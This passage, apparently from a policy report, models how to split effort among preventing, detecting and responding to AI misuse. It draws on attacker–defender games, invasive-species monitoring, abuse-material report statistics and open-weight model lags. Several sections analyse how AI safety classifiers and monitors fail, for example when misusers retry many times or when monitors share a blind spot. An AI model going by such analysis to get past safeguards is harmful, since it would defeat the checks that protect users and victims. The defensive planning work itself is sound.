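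The model also assumes that the defender's tools don't improve. If better AI made each unit of detection cheaper at a rate f per year, the denominator would become ρ + f − γ, and the result would depend on whether attackers improve faster than detection gets cheaper.

True deletion is rare in AI misuse, because filtering one model leaves all the others available, and each unfiltered release gives misusers new options. Most prevention of misuse therefore resembles reduction with a positive ξ.

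### Can only prevention stop irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that only prevention, not monitoring or repair, can control irreversible harm. Chapter 1 considers an agent that handles customers' money. In the worst scenario for this calculation, the agent has a 0.59% chance per session of causing an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. The firm wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. Just over 59% of those sessions involve an irreversible loss, so the average is at least $29,700. In a simulation where the size of losses varies realistically, the average is about $148,000.

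More monitoring can't lower these figures because the model's third assumption, A3, is that review never stops the irreversible act and only prevention affects it. Chapter 4 makes a similar assumption for monitors with a partial view by treating the harmful act as instantaneous. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that A3 is a claim about how a particular system works, which the system's designers must defend case by case.

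If monitoring stops a share q of these acts before they finish, it multiplies the irreversible part of the average by 1 − q. To reduce that part from $148,000 to below $2,500, monitoring alone has to stop 98.3% of the acts, even if it also eliminates every recoverable loss. Prevention alone would also have to remove 98.3% of the danger. If prevention and monitoring each stop 90% and fail independently, 1% of the danger remains and the average falls to about $1,500.

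A3 fits a model running on a misuser's own computer, where q is zero. It fits hosted models less well, because a classifier can block an answer before the user sees it. But a high blocking rate is less reassuring when misusers persist. If a classifier has a 98.3% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tries 100 times has an 82% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer bans the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 8%, provided the person can't open another account. Developers therefore need to respond quickly to the misuse that monitoring detects, even when the harm itself is irreversible.

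### When defence makes attack unprofitable

Majumdar and Chavan study an attacker who can give up. In their Stackelberg model, the defender first sets a rate of discovery, F, and a rate of repair, R, and the attacker sees both before choosing how fast to search. For AI misuse, F could represent testers looking for ways around a model's safeguards, and R could represent patching or withdrawing access after someone has found one.

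If the attacker searches at rate s, its chance of finding a weakness before the defender is

s / (s + F)

A successful attack lasts 1/R on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that it lasts and pays c for each unit of search speed. The first unit of speed raises the chance of success by about 1/F, and success is worth v/R. Searching is therefore unprofitable when

F·R ≥ v/c

When F·R is lower, the attacker searches, and its chance of success is 1 − √(F·R·c/v). Either faster discovery or faster repair can deter an attack, because both reduce the attacker's expected gain.

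In one example, v/c is 4, and F and R both start at 1. A break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time. Raising F by 1 costs 1.5, and raising R by 1 costs 2.

| Plan | F | R | Chance of a break-in | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Repair only | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 1.30 | 1.74 | 3.03 |
| Best mix | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
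| Cheapest full deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

Full deterrence is better than doing nothing, but it costs more than tolerating some attacks. The best plan uses both activities, but it is less than 0.1% better than the simpler plan of repair alone.

The choice depends on the price of each activity. If the price of discovery stays at 1.5, the best plan changes with the price of repair as follows:

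| Price of repair | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Enough repair to deter all attacks |
| 0.25 to 1.69 | Repair only, with some attacks continuing |
| 1.69 to 5.33 | Both |
| Above 5.33 | Discovery only |

If discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6, the defender should fund neither. Full deterrence is best if discovery costs 1 or less, whatever repair costs.

Cheaper attacks make fast repair more attractive. In one example, discovery costs 0.6 and repair costs 1.2. If the attacker's cost falls to an eighth of its usual level, the best plan puts all new spending into repair. The defender's total cost is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can only improve discovery.

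Nagaraj and Lee also find that defence can discourage attackers, but in their model only prevention can do this when the harm is irreversible. If prevention halves the harm from each unit of the attacker's effort, the attacker also halves its effort, and total harm falls to a quarter of its original level. This assumes the attacker's costs rise with the square of effort. If they rise with the cube, effort falls by less and total harm falls to 35%.

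These results hold only if the attacker knows how strong the defence is. State hackers may study a company's security, but a teenager trying an app probably doesn't know how quickly a platform removes images. Deterring casual misusers may therefore depend on publicity as well as fast removal.

### When attacks come in bursts

In 2002, Gordon and Loeb created a simpler model to calculate how much a firm should spend to protect its data. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) restates this model and extends it to attacks that come in bursts.

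In the original, spending reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, with diminishing returns. Suppose a firm expects to lose $65,000 and that spending z thousand dollars changes this, in thousands, to

65 / (1 + 0.1·z)

The first $10,000 halves the expected loss. The firm should stop at about $15,500, when another dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. It still expects to lose about $25,500. For the two kinds of curve that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss. This limit, too, is based only on the firm's own losses.

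Callegaro and colleagues model how a firm's protection and the rate of attacks on it change over time. Protection builds up with investment and wears out at 20% a year. Attacks initially arrive at a rate of 27 a year. Each attack makes another more likely for a while, because it adds 9 to this yearly rate and half of the increase takes about 17 days to fade. The expected total for the first year is about 61 attacks. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that earlier incidents similarly help to predict new errors by AI agents.

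Under the best plan, a firm invests more during a burst and less as the end of the year approaches. This cuts expected losses from $395,000 to $142,000. Compared with the best constant rate of investment, the plan produces up to 15% more net benefit for a firm that starts with almost no protection, but only 2.6% more for one that is already well protected.

Most of this gain comes from estimating the average number of attacks correctly rather than from reacting to individual attacks. A plan fixed in advance that uses the correct average of 61 attacks but ignores bursts does at most 0.6% worse than the best plan. If the firm plans for 27 attacks instead, the best plan beats it by 7.6% to 11.4%. However, the attackers in this model don't react to the defence, and each break-in costs the same on average during a burst as at other times. Reacting quickly could matter more if either assumption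 were wrong.

Callegaro and colleagues also find that a firm should invest less in protection that wears out faster, because each dollar buys less. In chapter 6 of Nagaraj and Lee, the cost of detection rises steeply, in part because the defender must keep reversible harm below a fixed level. A defender who weighed costs against benefits would instead let some of that harm rise.

### Lasting prevention or fast response?

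As attackers grow stronger, Nagaraj and Lee's defender moves money into prevention, while Majumdar and Chavan's can move it into repair. This is mainly because the two models treat harm differently. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the worst harm is permanent, so acting afterwards is too late. In Majumdar and Chavan's, harm stops as soon as the defender repairs the system, so fast repair is worth more when break-ins are frequent.

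For most AI misuse, a response can limit the harm but not fully undo it. Repairing a hacked computer stops further damage but doesn't recover stolen files. Removing an abusive image limits how many people see it but can't undo the victim's distress or delete private copies. Planners should therefore work out how much of the harm happens before any realistic response could arrive. If most of it happens in the first hour, cutting the removal time from four days to two achieves little, and the money would be better spent on prevention or on monitoring that blocks the act.

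The value of protection also depends on how long it lasts. If protection wears out at rate w and the planner discounts at rate ρ, one unit is worth 1/(ρ + w) years of full protection. At a 10% discount rate, that is 10 years with no wear, 3.3 years with 20% wear a year, and 0.9 years with 100%. Paying three times the annual price of monitoring for equally strong protection is therefore worthwhile at 20% wear, but not at 100%. Misusers who quickly find substitutes raise w, even if the original safeguard still works perfectly on its own model.

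Repairs can be lasting too, especially if they fix more than the case that prompted them. Majumdar and Chavan compare narrow and broad patches. Suppose testers try one of 100 possible attacks at random in each round. If each patch fixes only the attack tried, testers need about 519 rounds on average to fix them all. If the attacks form ten equal families and each patch fixes a whole family, they need about 29. Both figures assume that later changes don't undo earlier fixes, although retraining a model sometimes does. A response team that studies why an attack worked can therefore provide some of the benefits of prevention.

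Lasting prevention is also easier to underfund, because many of its benefits go to other people. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulated network of 200 firms, a break-in at one can spread to others, but each firm counts only its own losses. Requiring the level of prevention that is best for the whole network reduces expected harm by 39%. The requirement is highest for the firms whose failures would spread to the most others. A similar rule for AI misuse would require the most prevention from developers whose models give a new harmful capability to the most people.

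## How should effort be split when the stock of harm is hidden?

The benchmark assumes that the planner knows the harm stock, H, at every moment. A real planner sees reports, and their number depends on how hard people look as well as on how much harm there is:

reports = harm × fraction detected

Suppose 1,000 abusive images are in circulation and platforms find 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. A year later there are 900 images, but better scanning finds 30% of them, so reports rise to 270. Harm has fallen by a tenth, while reports have nearly tripled. A planner who used reports to measure harm might drop a policy that had worked.

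### What produced the jump in AI-related reports?

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting online child sexual exploitation. It received 6,835 reports linked to generative AI in the first half of 2024 and 440,419 in the first half of 2025, a 64-fold increase (NCMEC, *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”*, 2025). *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) gives 6,835 as the total for 2023–2024, but that figure covers only the first half of 2024. The full-year totals were 4,700 for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material*.

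Most of the jump came from one company. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites a slightly higher total of 485,000 reports for the first half of 2025, with 380,000 from Amazon, 75,000 from OpenAI and about 30,000 from everyone else. Amazon was checking material from the public web before training its models on it, by comparing each file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse material. Its reports did not concern people using AI to make images. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, and companies ticked it for very different things. Amazon's data filtering, which is prevention, therefore looked like a surge in misuse.

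Most of the flagged files weren't abuse material at all, because Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match. After human review, Amazon found that 99.60% of the 1,098,047 reports from this scanning in 2025 were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest, so there were 250 false reports for every true one. Yet the scanner was seldom wrong about any given file. Amazon scanned billions of items, and even if that means only two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one in 1,800. When the thing sought is rare enough, a small error rate produces far more false alarms than finds. The reporting equation therefore needs another term:

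reports = harm × fraction detected + false alarms

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 1.5 million AI-related reports for all of 2025. The categories below don't quite add up to the total because NCMEC gives rounded minimums.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scanning of training data | 1.1 million |
| AI tools used to alter abuse material, without text prompts | Over 145,000 |
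| AI involved in some unknown way | Over 133,000 |
| Attempts to make abuse material with uploaded images and prompts | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in other training data | Over 12,000 |
| Making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still includes Amazon's submissions in its headline figure of 1.5 million. Without them, the total would be close to the figure of just over 400,000 that EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) takes from the research institute Childlight.

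Reports can also fall when harm doesn't. In Senate testimony, Coffren (2025) describes a drop in the CyberTipline's overall total. NCMEC attributes the drop to less reporting by a handful of platforms and to end-to-end encryption, which stops companies from seeing what users send. Legal duties increase reporting. Platforms made 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after Congress made them compulsory. If the amount of trafficking stayed the same, the old system picked up only 8% of what the new one does.

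AI-generated abuse material probably did increase a lot. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that looks for abuse material online, found 210 webpages containing AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, The Japan Times reported. IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its counts also depend on how hard it searches, but a fivefold rise is a more believable estimate of how much the harm grew than a 64-fold rise.

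### From reports to beliefs

A planner who can't see H can still assign probabilities to its possible values. This probability distribution is called a belief, and Bayes' rule says how a new observation should change it. Suppose harm is either low or high, and the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that it is high. A month with many reports happens 60% of the time when harm is high and 20% of the time when it is low. After such a month, the probability of high harm is

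(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%

After a month with few reports, it is 18%.

The calculation has to include detection effort, because many reports are weaker evidence of high harm when more people are looking for misuse. If a larger monitoring team makes a month with many reports 90% likely under high harm and 50% likely under low harm, the same observation raises the probability of high harm only to 44%.

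Harm also changes between observations, so the planner must project the belief forward in time before each new update. Repeating these two steps, prediction and update, is called filtering. *Monitoring as a partially observable decision problem* (Fackler and Haight, 2014) describes a planner who chooses actions from the belief alone, because the belief already contains everything useful from past observations. The best action minimises today's expected cost plus the expected cost of the beliefs that could follow from it. This kind of problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is much harder to solve than one with a visible state, since even three possible levels of harm allow infinitely many beliefs.

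### When the best estimate is good enough

In one well-known case, a planner can filter the observations to get the best estimate of H, then respond as if that estimate were true. Engineers call this the separation principle. It requires that the state changes linearly, that losses rise with the square of the state and of the effort, that random shocks and measurement errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and that the planner's actions don't affect the accuracy of the measurements.

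A one-month example shows why it works. Suppose the planner removes u units of harm, the remaining harm costs (H − u)², and the effort costs u². If the estimate of H is Ĥ and its variance is V, the expected cost is

(Ĥ − u)² + V + u²

The best choice is u = Ĥ/2, whatever V is. If the estimate is 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the planner should remove 50 units, just as if H were known to be 100. The uncertainty adds 900 to the expected cost for every choice of u.

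Detection can lower V. Monitoring that halves the standard deviation reduces V from 900 to 225, which saves 675. A planner who treated the estimate as the truth would see no reason to fund monitoring. So even where the estimate is enough to decide the response, it isn't enough to decide how much to spend on detection. When detection and response share a budget, the planner has to choose them together.

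The benchmark doesn't meet the conditions, partly because response effort multiplies H, but it has a similar property. For any fixed schedule of effort, its cost depends only on the average of the possible values of H. If C is known and the planner will learn nothing more about H, the best plan is therefore the one for a known H equal to that average, so uncertainty about H doesn't by itself favour any lever.

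### When monitoring is worth buying

Suppose high harm will cause a loss of 50 this month unless the planner responds. A response costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. If harm is low, there is no loss to prevent. Without more information, the planner should respond when the probability of high harm, π, is above 40%, because the expected loss, 50π, is then more than 20.

An audit that costs 4 and always reveals the truth changes the choice. The planner pays for the audit and then responds only if harm is high, at an expected cost of

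4 + 20π

Auditing is better than doing nothing when π is above 13%, and better than responding immediately when π is below 80%. Outside that range, the planner is already sure enough that the audit probably won't change the decision. The audit is most valuable at π = 40%, where the planner is undecided.

A less accurate audit is useful over a narrower range of π. If it detects 60% of high-harm cases and never raises a false alarm, it is worth doing only when π is between 22% and 50%. If it detects fewer than a third of those cases, it is never worth spending 4 on.

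A small amount of monitoring can have no value. At π = 50%, the planner would respond even without an audit. If an audit that finds 20% of cases turns up nothing, the probability falls only to 44%, which is still above the 40% threshold, so the planner would respond whatever the result. Only an audit that finds more than a third of cases could change the decision. Spreading a detection budget thinly over many kinds of misuse may therefore produce a lot of information that changes no decisions.

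### How few reports lead to fewer reports

Organisations often set monitoring budgets by the number of cases found. Suppose the number of harmful cases stays at 1,000, each reviewer finds 9% of them a year, and a platform employs one reviewer for every 100 reports in the previous year. Starting with 300 reports and three reviewers, it finds 270. It then cuts staffing to 2.7 reviewers and finds 243 the next year. After ten years it finds about 105, so harm appears to have fallen steadily even though it stayed at 1,000.

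A planner who uses Bayes' rule can fall into the same trap by misreading the absence of detected harm. Suppose again that an audit finds 60% of cases, that low harm has a 5% chance of becoming high each month, and that high harm lasts until someone responds. The planner starts at π = 30%, audits and finds nothing. The probability drops to 15%, too low to justify another audit.

If the planner then correctly treats the following months as uninformative, the probability rises to 19% after one month and 23% after two. Another audit is then worth buying. If the planner instead counts each month without an audit as another clean audit, their estimate soon falls below 4% and stays there, even though the correct probability after a year without checks is 54%.

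Both planners see no reports, so their evidence also includes the record of when monitoring was running and how much it could have found. When a platform publishes only the number of cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a month with no cases had no misuse or no monitoring.

### What invasive-species models add

Ecologists have studied these choices in more detail, because a new pest is often present for years before anyone notices. Haight and Polasky (2010), in *Optimal control of an invasive species with imperfect information*, consider a site with no, moderate or high infestation. The manager can do nothing, monitor, treat, or both monitor and treat.

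In their main example, which Fackler and Haight reproduce, a moderate infestation costs 10 per period and a high one 20. Treatment costs 20 and perfect monitoring costs 4. Without treatment, a clean site has a 20% chance of becoming moderately infested in the next period, and a moderate infestation has a 20% chance of becoming high. Treatment clears a moderate infestation 80% of the time and a high one 60% of the time. The manager also gets a rough signal for free.

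As in the two-state example, the best policy is to do nothing when the manager is fairly sure that the site is clean, monitor when the odds are roughly even, and treat when the manager is fairly sure that it is infested. Monitoring and treating in the same period is never best, because the manager can predict the result of treatment well enough without paying to check it. According to *Optimal control of an invasive species with imperfect information*, free and perfect monitoring would lower expected costs by 20% to 30% compared with no monitoring.

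Fackler and Haight add a version in which the manager sees the monitoring result before deciding whether to treat. The manager should then skip monitoring and leave the site alone when

P(high) + P(moderate)/2 < 0.25

approximately, and skip it and treat when the chance of a clean site is below about 25%. With a 50% chance of no infestation, 40% of a moderate one and 10% of a high one, the sum is 0.3, so monitoring is worthwhile. With chances of 80%, 20% and 0%, the sum is 0.1, and the manager should do nothing.

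Monitoring is worth less when its information is old. In the standard version, monitoring describes the site just before the next decision. Expected costs are 7% to 10% higher if it instead describes the site before the latest treatment and spread. Reports of AI misuse that arrive months late have the same problem.

Free information also makes paid monitoring less valuable. Perfect monitoring cuts costs by 7% to 9% when it is the only source of information, but by only 4% to 5% when public sightings and treatment crews' observations already provide some. This is another reason to spend less on detection when victims report most abuse themselves.

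Fackler and Haight also correct Haight and Polasky's assumption that a monitor which names the true level more often must be more informative. Under a safer test from the statistician David Blackwell, one monitor is at least as good as another for every decision if someone could reproduce the other's results by adding random errors to its own. The supposedly superior of Haight and Polasky's two imperfect monitors fails this test, and a manager who can choose between them does about half a percent better than one who always uses it. The gain is small, but the point matters for AI misuse because a classifier that catches more abuse than a stricter one is always better if it raises no false alarms, but not necessarily if it raises more of them.

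#### Finding a problem while it is small

In Haight and Polasky's model, monitoring is either on or off. Mehta, Haight and colleagues (2006), in *Detection Strategies in Invasive Species Management*, let the manager choose how intensively to search before deciding how much to control. The chance of finding the species depends on search effort and population density. Intensive search and control are best for very damaging species such as the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, while much lower levels are often best for less damaging ones. The later paper, *Optimal detection and control strategies for invasive species management* (2007), finds that the best search effort depends mainly on the species' detectability and biology. Horie and Homans (2007) point out that spending more on search lets managers find infestations while they are smaller.

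Early search has a drawback, though. Suppose the chance of finding a problem is

1 − e^(−effort × size/100)

It takes 0.69 units of effort to have an even chance of finding a problem of size 100, and 6.9 units for a problem of size 10. Detection therefore takes the most effort when a problem is small, which is when finding it would do the most good. Waiting may be sensible if a small problem grows slowly, but if it grows fast or does permanent damage, the extra effort to find it early can be worthwhile. Prevention can be worthwhile in those cases too, since it doesn't require anyone to find the problem first.

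*Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* adds that new infestations keep arriving and that managers don't know their number, size or location. Less surveillance lets infestations grow and spread further before anyone finds them, which raises the later costs of damage and control. AI misuse is similar in that clearing up one forum doesn't stop another from opening.

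#### Choosing among all three levers

*Prevent, search or destroy?* (Rout, Moore and McCarthy, 2014) presents the first partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to cover quarantine, surveillance and control of an invasive species together. These correspond to preventing, detecting and responding to AI misuse. The manager may not know how far the species has spread, or even whether it is present.

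Suppose we add prevention to the earlier two-state example. Spending 1 on prevention lowers the chance of low harm becoming high from 5% to 1%, and a rise from low to high harm costs 50. Each month the team can do prevention, run an audit and respond to what it finds, or respond immediately. The next table shows the best choice for different probabilities that harm is high.

| Share of high-harm cases the audit finds | Prevention | Audit | Immediate response |
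|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 16% | 16% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 60% | Below 25% | 25% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 30% | Below 40% | Never | Above 40% |

As harm becomes harder to find, effort should shift from detection to prevention when the amount of harm is probably low, and to response when it is probably high. The shift to response depends on having a response that works without knowing exactly where the harm is, such as patching every copy of a program. Taking down abusive images requires knowing where they are, so in that case the effort should shift mostly to prevention.

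*Optimally managing under imperfect detection* reaches a compatible conclusion about a parasitic weed in South Australia. The choice between a cheap, less efficient treatment and an expensive, more efficient one depends on how likely the weed is to be present and how well managers can detect it.

Responding to harm can also help planners learn how much of it there is. *Learning-by-catching* models managers who don't know how many invasive snakes there are. Catching snakes reduces the population and helps managers estimate its size, and counting this second benefit changes the best plan. Takedown teams learn similarly, such as when one removed image leads them to a group that shares hundreds more. A planner who ignores this benefit will undervalue response when little is known about the harm.

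### Which lever gains in the benchmark?

In the benchmark, the effect of hidden harm depends on whether the planner can find out more, whether the estimate is biased, and whether response can reach the harm.

The value of learning H strengthens the case for detection when the planner is undecided between prevention and response. Suppose a third of would-be misusers have the capability, and H is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. With the earlier example values, a distant horizon and all later effort on response, a unit of prevention is worth 0.40 in both cases. A unit of response is worth 0.08 if H is low and 0.72 if H is high, which also averages 0.40. A planner who knew H would choose the better option and get 0.56 per unit on average. The planner could therefore devote up to 29% of the effort at that moment to learning H and do no worse on average. If H were certain to be between 0.1 and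 0.4, prevention would always be the better choice, so learning H would be worth nothing.

Underestimating harm keeps effort in prevention for too long. In the ten-year example, the best plan moves from prevention to response after a little over three years. Suppose a planner sees only a third of the harm, believes that is all of it, and switches when response seems to remove more harm than prevention avoids. The switch then comes after about 5.7 years, and the total cost rises from 5.8 to 6.4. False alarms make the stock look larger, so the planner moves effort to response too early.

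A planner who can see only a third of the harm may still be right to favour prevention, if the rest can't be removed. Suppose H is 0.5, a third of would-be misusers have the capability, and responders can never reach two thirds of all harm. Hidden harm then lasts five years on average, compared with one year for harm that a full response can remove. The value of response falls from 0.40 to 0.13, while the value of prevention rises from 0.40 to 1.47 because most of the harm it avoids would have lasted a long time.

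Detection that blocks misuse at the source also becomes more valuable, since monitors may detect a request to make an image even if nobody can track the image afterwards. Its value rises in the same proportion as prevention's, so the threshold between the two stays at a capability spread of about 55%. With open weights, monitors can't detect the request either, so only prevention becomes more valuable.

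### Harms that no monitor can reveal

More monitors don't always help. Chapter 4 of Nagaraj and Lee treats safeguards on AI agents in finance as a control problem in which monitors detect only part of what is happening. It sorts harmful changes into three classes by how visible they are to the monitors as a group. Some changes fall into a null subspace, which means they don't affect any monitor's reading. For example, if one monitor scans public posts and another scans app-store adverts, neither will detect a growing private chat group, however sensitive they are.

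Shared weaknesses also set a lower limit on missed harm. If each of three monitors misses 20% of abuse and their errors are independent, less than 1% gets past all three. But if they are built on the same AI model, and a quarter of each one's misses are abuse that the model can't recognise, they all miss the same 5%. If their other misses are independent, 5.4% gets past all three, and adding more copies can't bring this below 5%. A different kind of detector, such as victims' reports, would help more than a fourth copy.

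Nagaraj and Lee treat the timing of interventions as an impulse-control problem, in which the controller acts at separate moments and each action carries a penalty. The best rule in such problems is often to act only once the estimated probability of danger passes a threshold. In the two-state example, the threshold for responding without an audit is 40%. A response with a smaller penalty has a lower threshold, so a platform should be quicker to slow down a suspicious account than to delete it. The threshold doesn't help with harm in the null subspace, because no observation would raise the estimate above it.

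### Separating harm from detection

Several recent proposals apply filtering to AI risk. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) models a single AI system whose risk cannot be observed directly and attributes that risk to the system's data, its hardware and the model itself. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, measures the prediction error, updates its estimates of the three sources of risk, and adjusts the system's use of each source. It separates slow changes in risk from the fast changes of ordinary operation.

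CENTRY is designed for the risk of a deployed system, not for deliberate misuse across society. It doesn't need to be given the true level of risk at each step, which is attractive when harm is hidden but makes its assumptions more important. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which source is responsible. Reports of misuse raise the same difficulty, since 270 reports could mean 900 cases with 30% detected or 2,700 with 10% detected. A filter can't tell these apart without outside information about detection.

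Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, look for that information in other data. They point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on the true risk per use, the amount of use, and the chance that someone notices and reports an incident. Their method corrects for late reports, divides by a measure of use, and adjusts for media attention. It then helps to place each kind of incident in one of six phases:

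- no evidence that it occurs
- rare
- expanding rapidly without effective controls
- common and uncontrolled
- common but controlled
- rare and controlled

The phases help divide effort because they suggest different actions, from early-warning monitoring to audits and sustained enforcement. The important sign of rapid expansion is incidents growing faster than use. If both double, the risk per use stays the same, though total harm doubles.

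Self-driving cars provide a test, because companies in California must report collisions and the distance their cars travel. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 incidents that the media covered between July 2014 and February 2025. Media reports appeared 170 days late on average, and 57% of months had no recorded incident. They used a hidden Markov model, which filters observations as in the two-state example but with six states. They concluded that such models were inadequate on their own and should inform a panel of experts, who would decide the phase.

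Deepfake fraud has no equivalent of distance travelled, so Abraham and colleagues measure use by counting the "stars" that users have given to eight popular deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight every two years. They use Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention. They then look for dates at which the adjusted series changes level or trend, and find a lasting shift rather than the repeated rises and falls seen with self-driving cars. Their measure of use is the weak point, because GitHub stars probably reflect programmers' interest and would miss most people who use a simple app. If use has grown faster than the star counts, the method overstates the rise in risk per use.

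Comparing the results of two independent detectors can help estimate what fraction of the harm has been found. Suppose a platform's scanner finds 300 images and victims report 100, including 30 that the scanner also found. The scanner has found 30% of the reported images. If it also found 30% of the unreported ones, there are about 1,000 images in total. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous images, and it leaves out harm that neither method can detect.

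Surveys of victims avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a platform's scanning. Kale and colleagues cite one in which 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them. Repeating the survey each year would show whether the share was rising, as long as teenagers' willingness to answer honestly stayed the same.

Direct audits are harder for child abuse material. Kale and colleagues explain that developers can use lists of hashes but generally can't hold or train on the images, and that deliberately generating such images to test a model is illegal in the United States. Hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF may hold the material but can't test what a model can generate. Law enforcement agencies can hold the material and test models, but may lack the money or expertise. Even a planner with a large detection budget therefore needs their cooperation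 to find out how much of this misuse the monitors miss.

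## How fast do capabilities spread, and how well does each lever work?

The benchmark uses invented numbers, and research from 2025 and 2026 can replace some of them. But researchers have often measured a related quantity rather than the parameter itself. For example, a company can test how many attacks its classifier stops on its own model, whereas b is the share of new harm that detection stops across every model misusers can reach.

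### How long does a lead last?

Withholding a model's weights holds misusers back only until somebody releases a comparable model for download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that delay by counting the days since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Other major open releases since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind at launch.

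Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla, a software non-profit, found a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Three to four months is therefore a fairly solid figure for general ability.

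The lag in hacking ability is longer. Lee and Barry (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

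These lags do not measure how many misusers can use a model on the day it appears. The strongest open models are too big for most people's machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight high-end data-centre chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index, but the best one that fits on a single chip trailed it by 23. Misusers can rent computers, so model size is more of an expense than a barrier. For deepfakes even the expense is small, since a good home computer is enough. The lags also overstate the delay for some misusers, who can reach the closed model itself through its ordinary interface.

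The benchmark can still include the lag. Delaying the spread by a month avoids about η(1 − C)/12 units of new harm in the long run. With η at 1 and C near zero, a four-month delay avoids 0.33 units and a seven-month delay avoids 0.58, provided misusers have no other way to get the capabilities.

It also shortens the plan, because the benchmark's figure of 3.3 years of prevention is based on prevention working for that long. A company acting alone can count on a few months of prevention for each new capability, and then has to start again with the next one. Making prevention last longer depends on the developers of open-weight models filtering or withholding too.

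### Counting deepfake models

The closest we have to a measure of how far sexual deepfakes have spread is a count of the add-on files that reproduce a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", a tag uploaders also used for people with modest Instagram followings. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

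Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open-weight image model. By December users were adding almost 2,400 a month, nearly twice the average since the site opened. Among the more popular variants the researchers checked by hand, 29% of those built on Flux were deepfake models, compared with 7% of those built on Stable Diffusion. Better methods for making add-on files were spreading at about the same time, so Flux may not explain the whole jump. But the pattern suggests that a capability spreads in steps, with each new base model, and that prevention is most useful just before a release.

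The count allows a crude estimate of how fast the capability spreads. In December 2024 the collection grew by about 7.5%, or roughly 0.9 a year. The benchmark's C grows at exactly that rate when it is at 0.1, but the match is a coincidence. The collection counts models rather than people, and one user had uploaded 975 of them, while half of the uploaders had shared only one. It also omits models that people make but don't share.

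Kamachee and colleagues cite a better measure, a count of people. In September 2023, 34 services for making such images had over 24 million visitors. Some were probably just curious, and nobody knows how many would-be misusers there are, so even this count doesn't give a share of them.

Alibaba's Wan 2.x family produced 94% of the sexual AI videos on Civitai that came from the leading open-weight models the study tracked. One developer's choice about training data could therefore have affected most of that output, at least until users switched to other models.

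### How much harm does access add?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated something like η, the benchmark's flow of new harm, for nine kinds of cyberattack. In each, expected harm is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, small improvements add up quickly. If AI raised each one by 20%, harm would slightly more than double.

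Murray and colleagues estimate that the AI available in late 2025 increased harm in seven of the nine cases, most of all for phishing by unskilled criminals. These estimates are less reliable than they look, because nine human experts assessed only one case, ransomware attacks on small firms, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest of the estimates. Where both groups made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Better data will be hard to get, since attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

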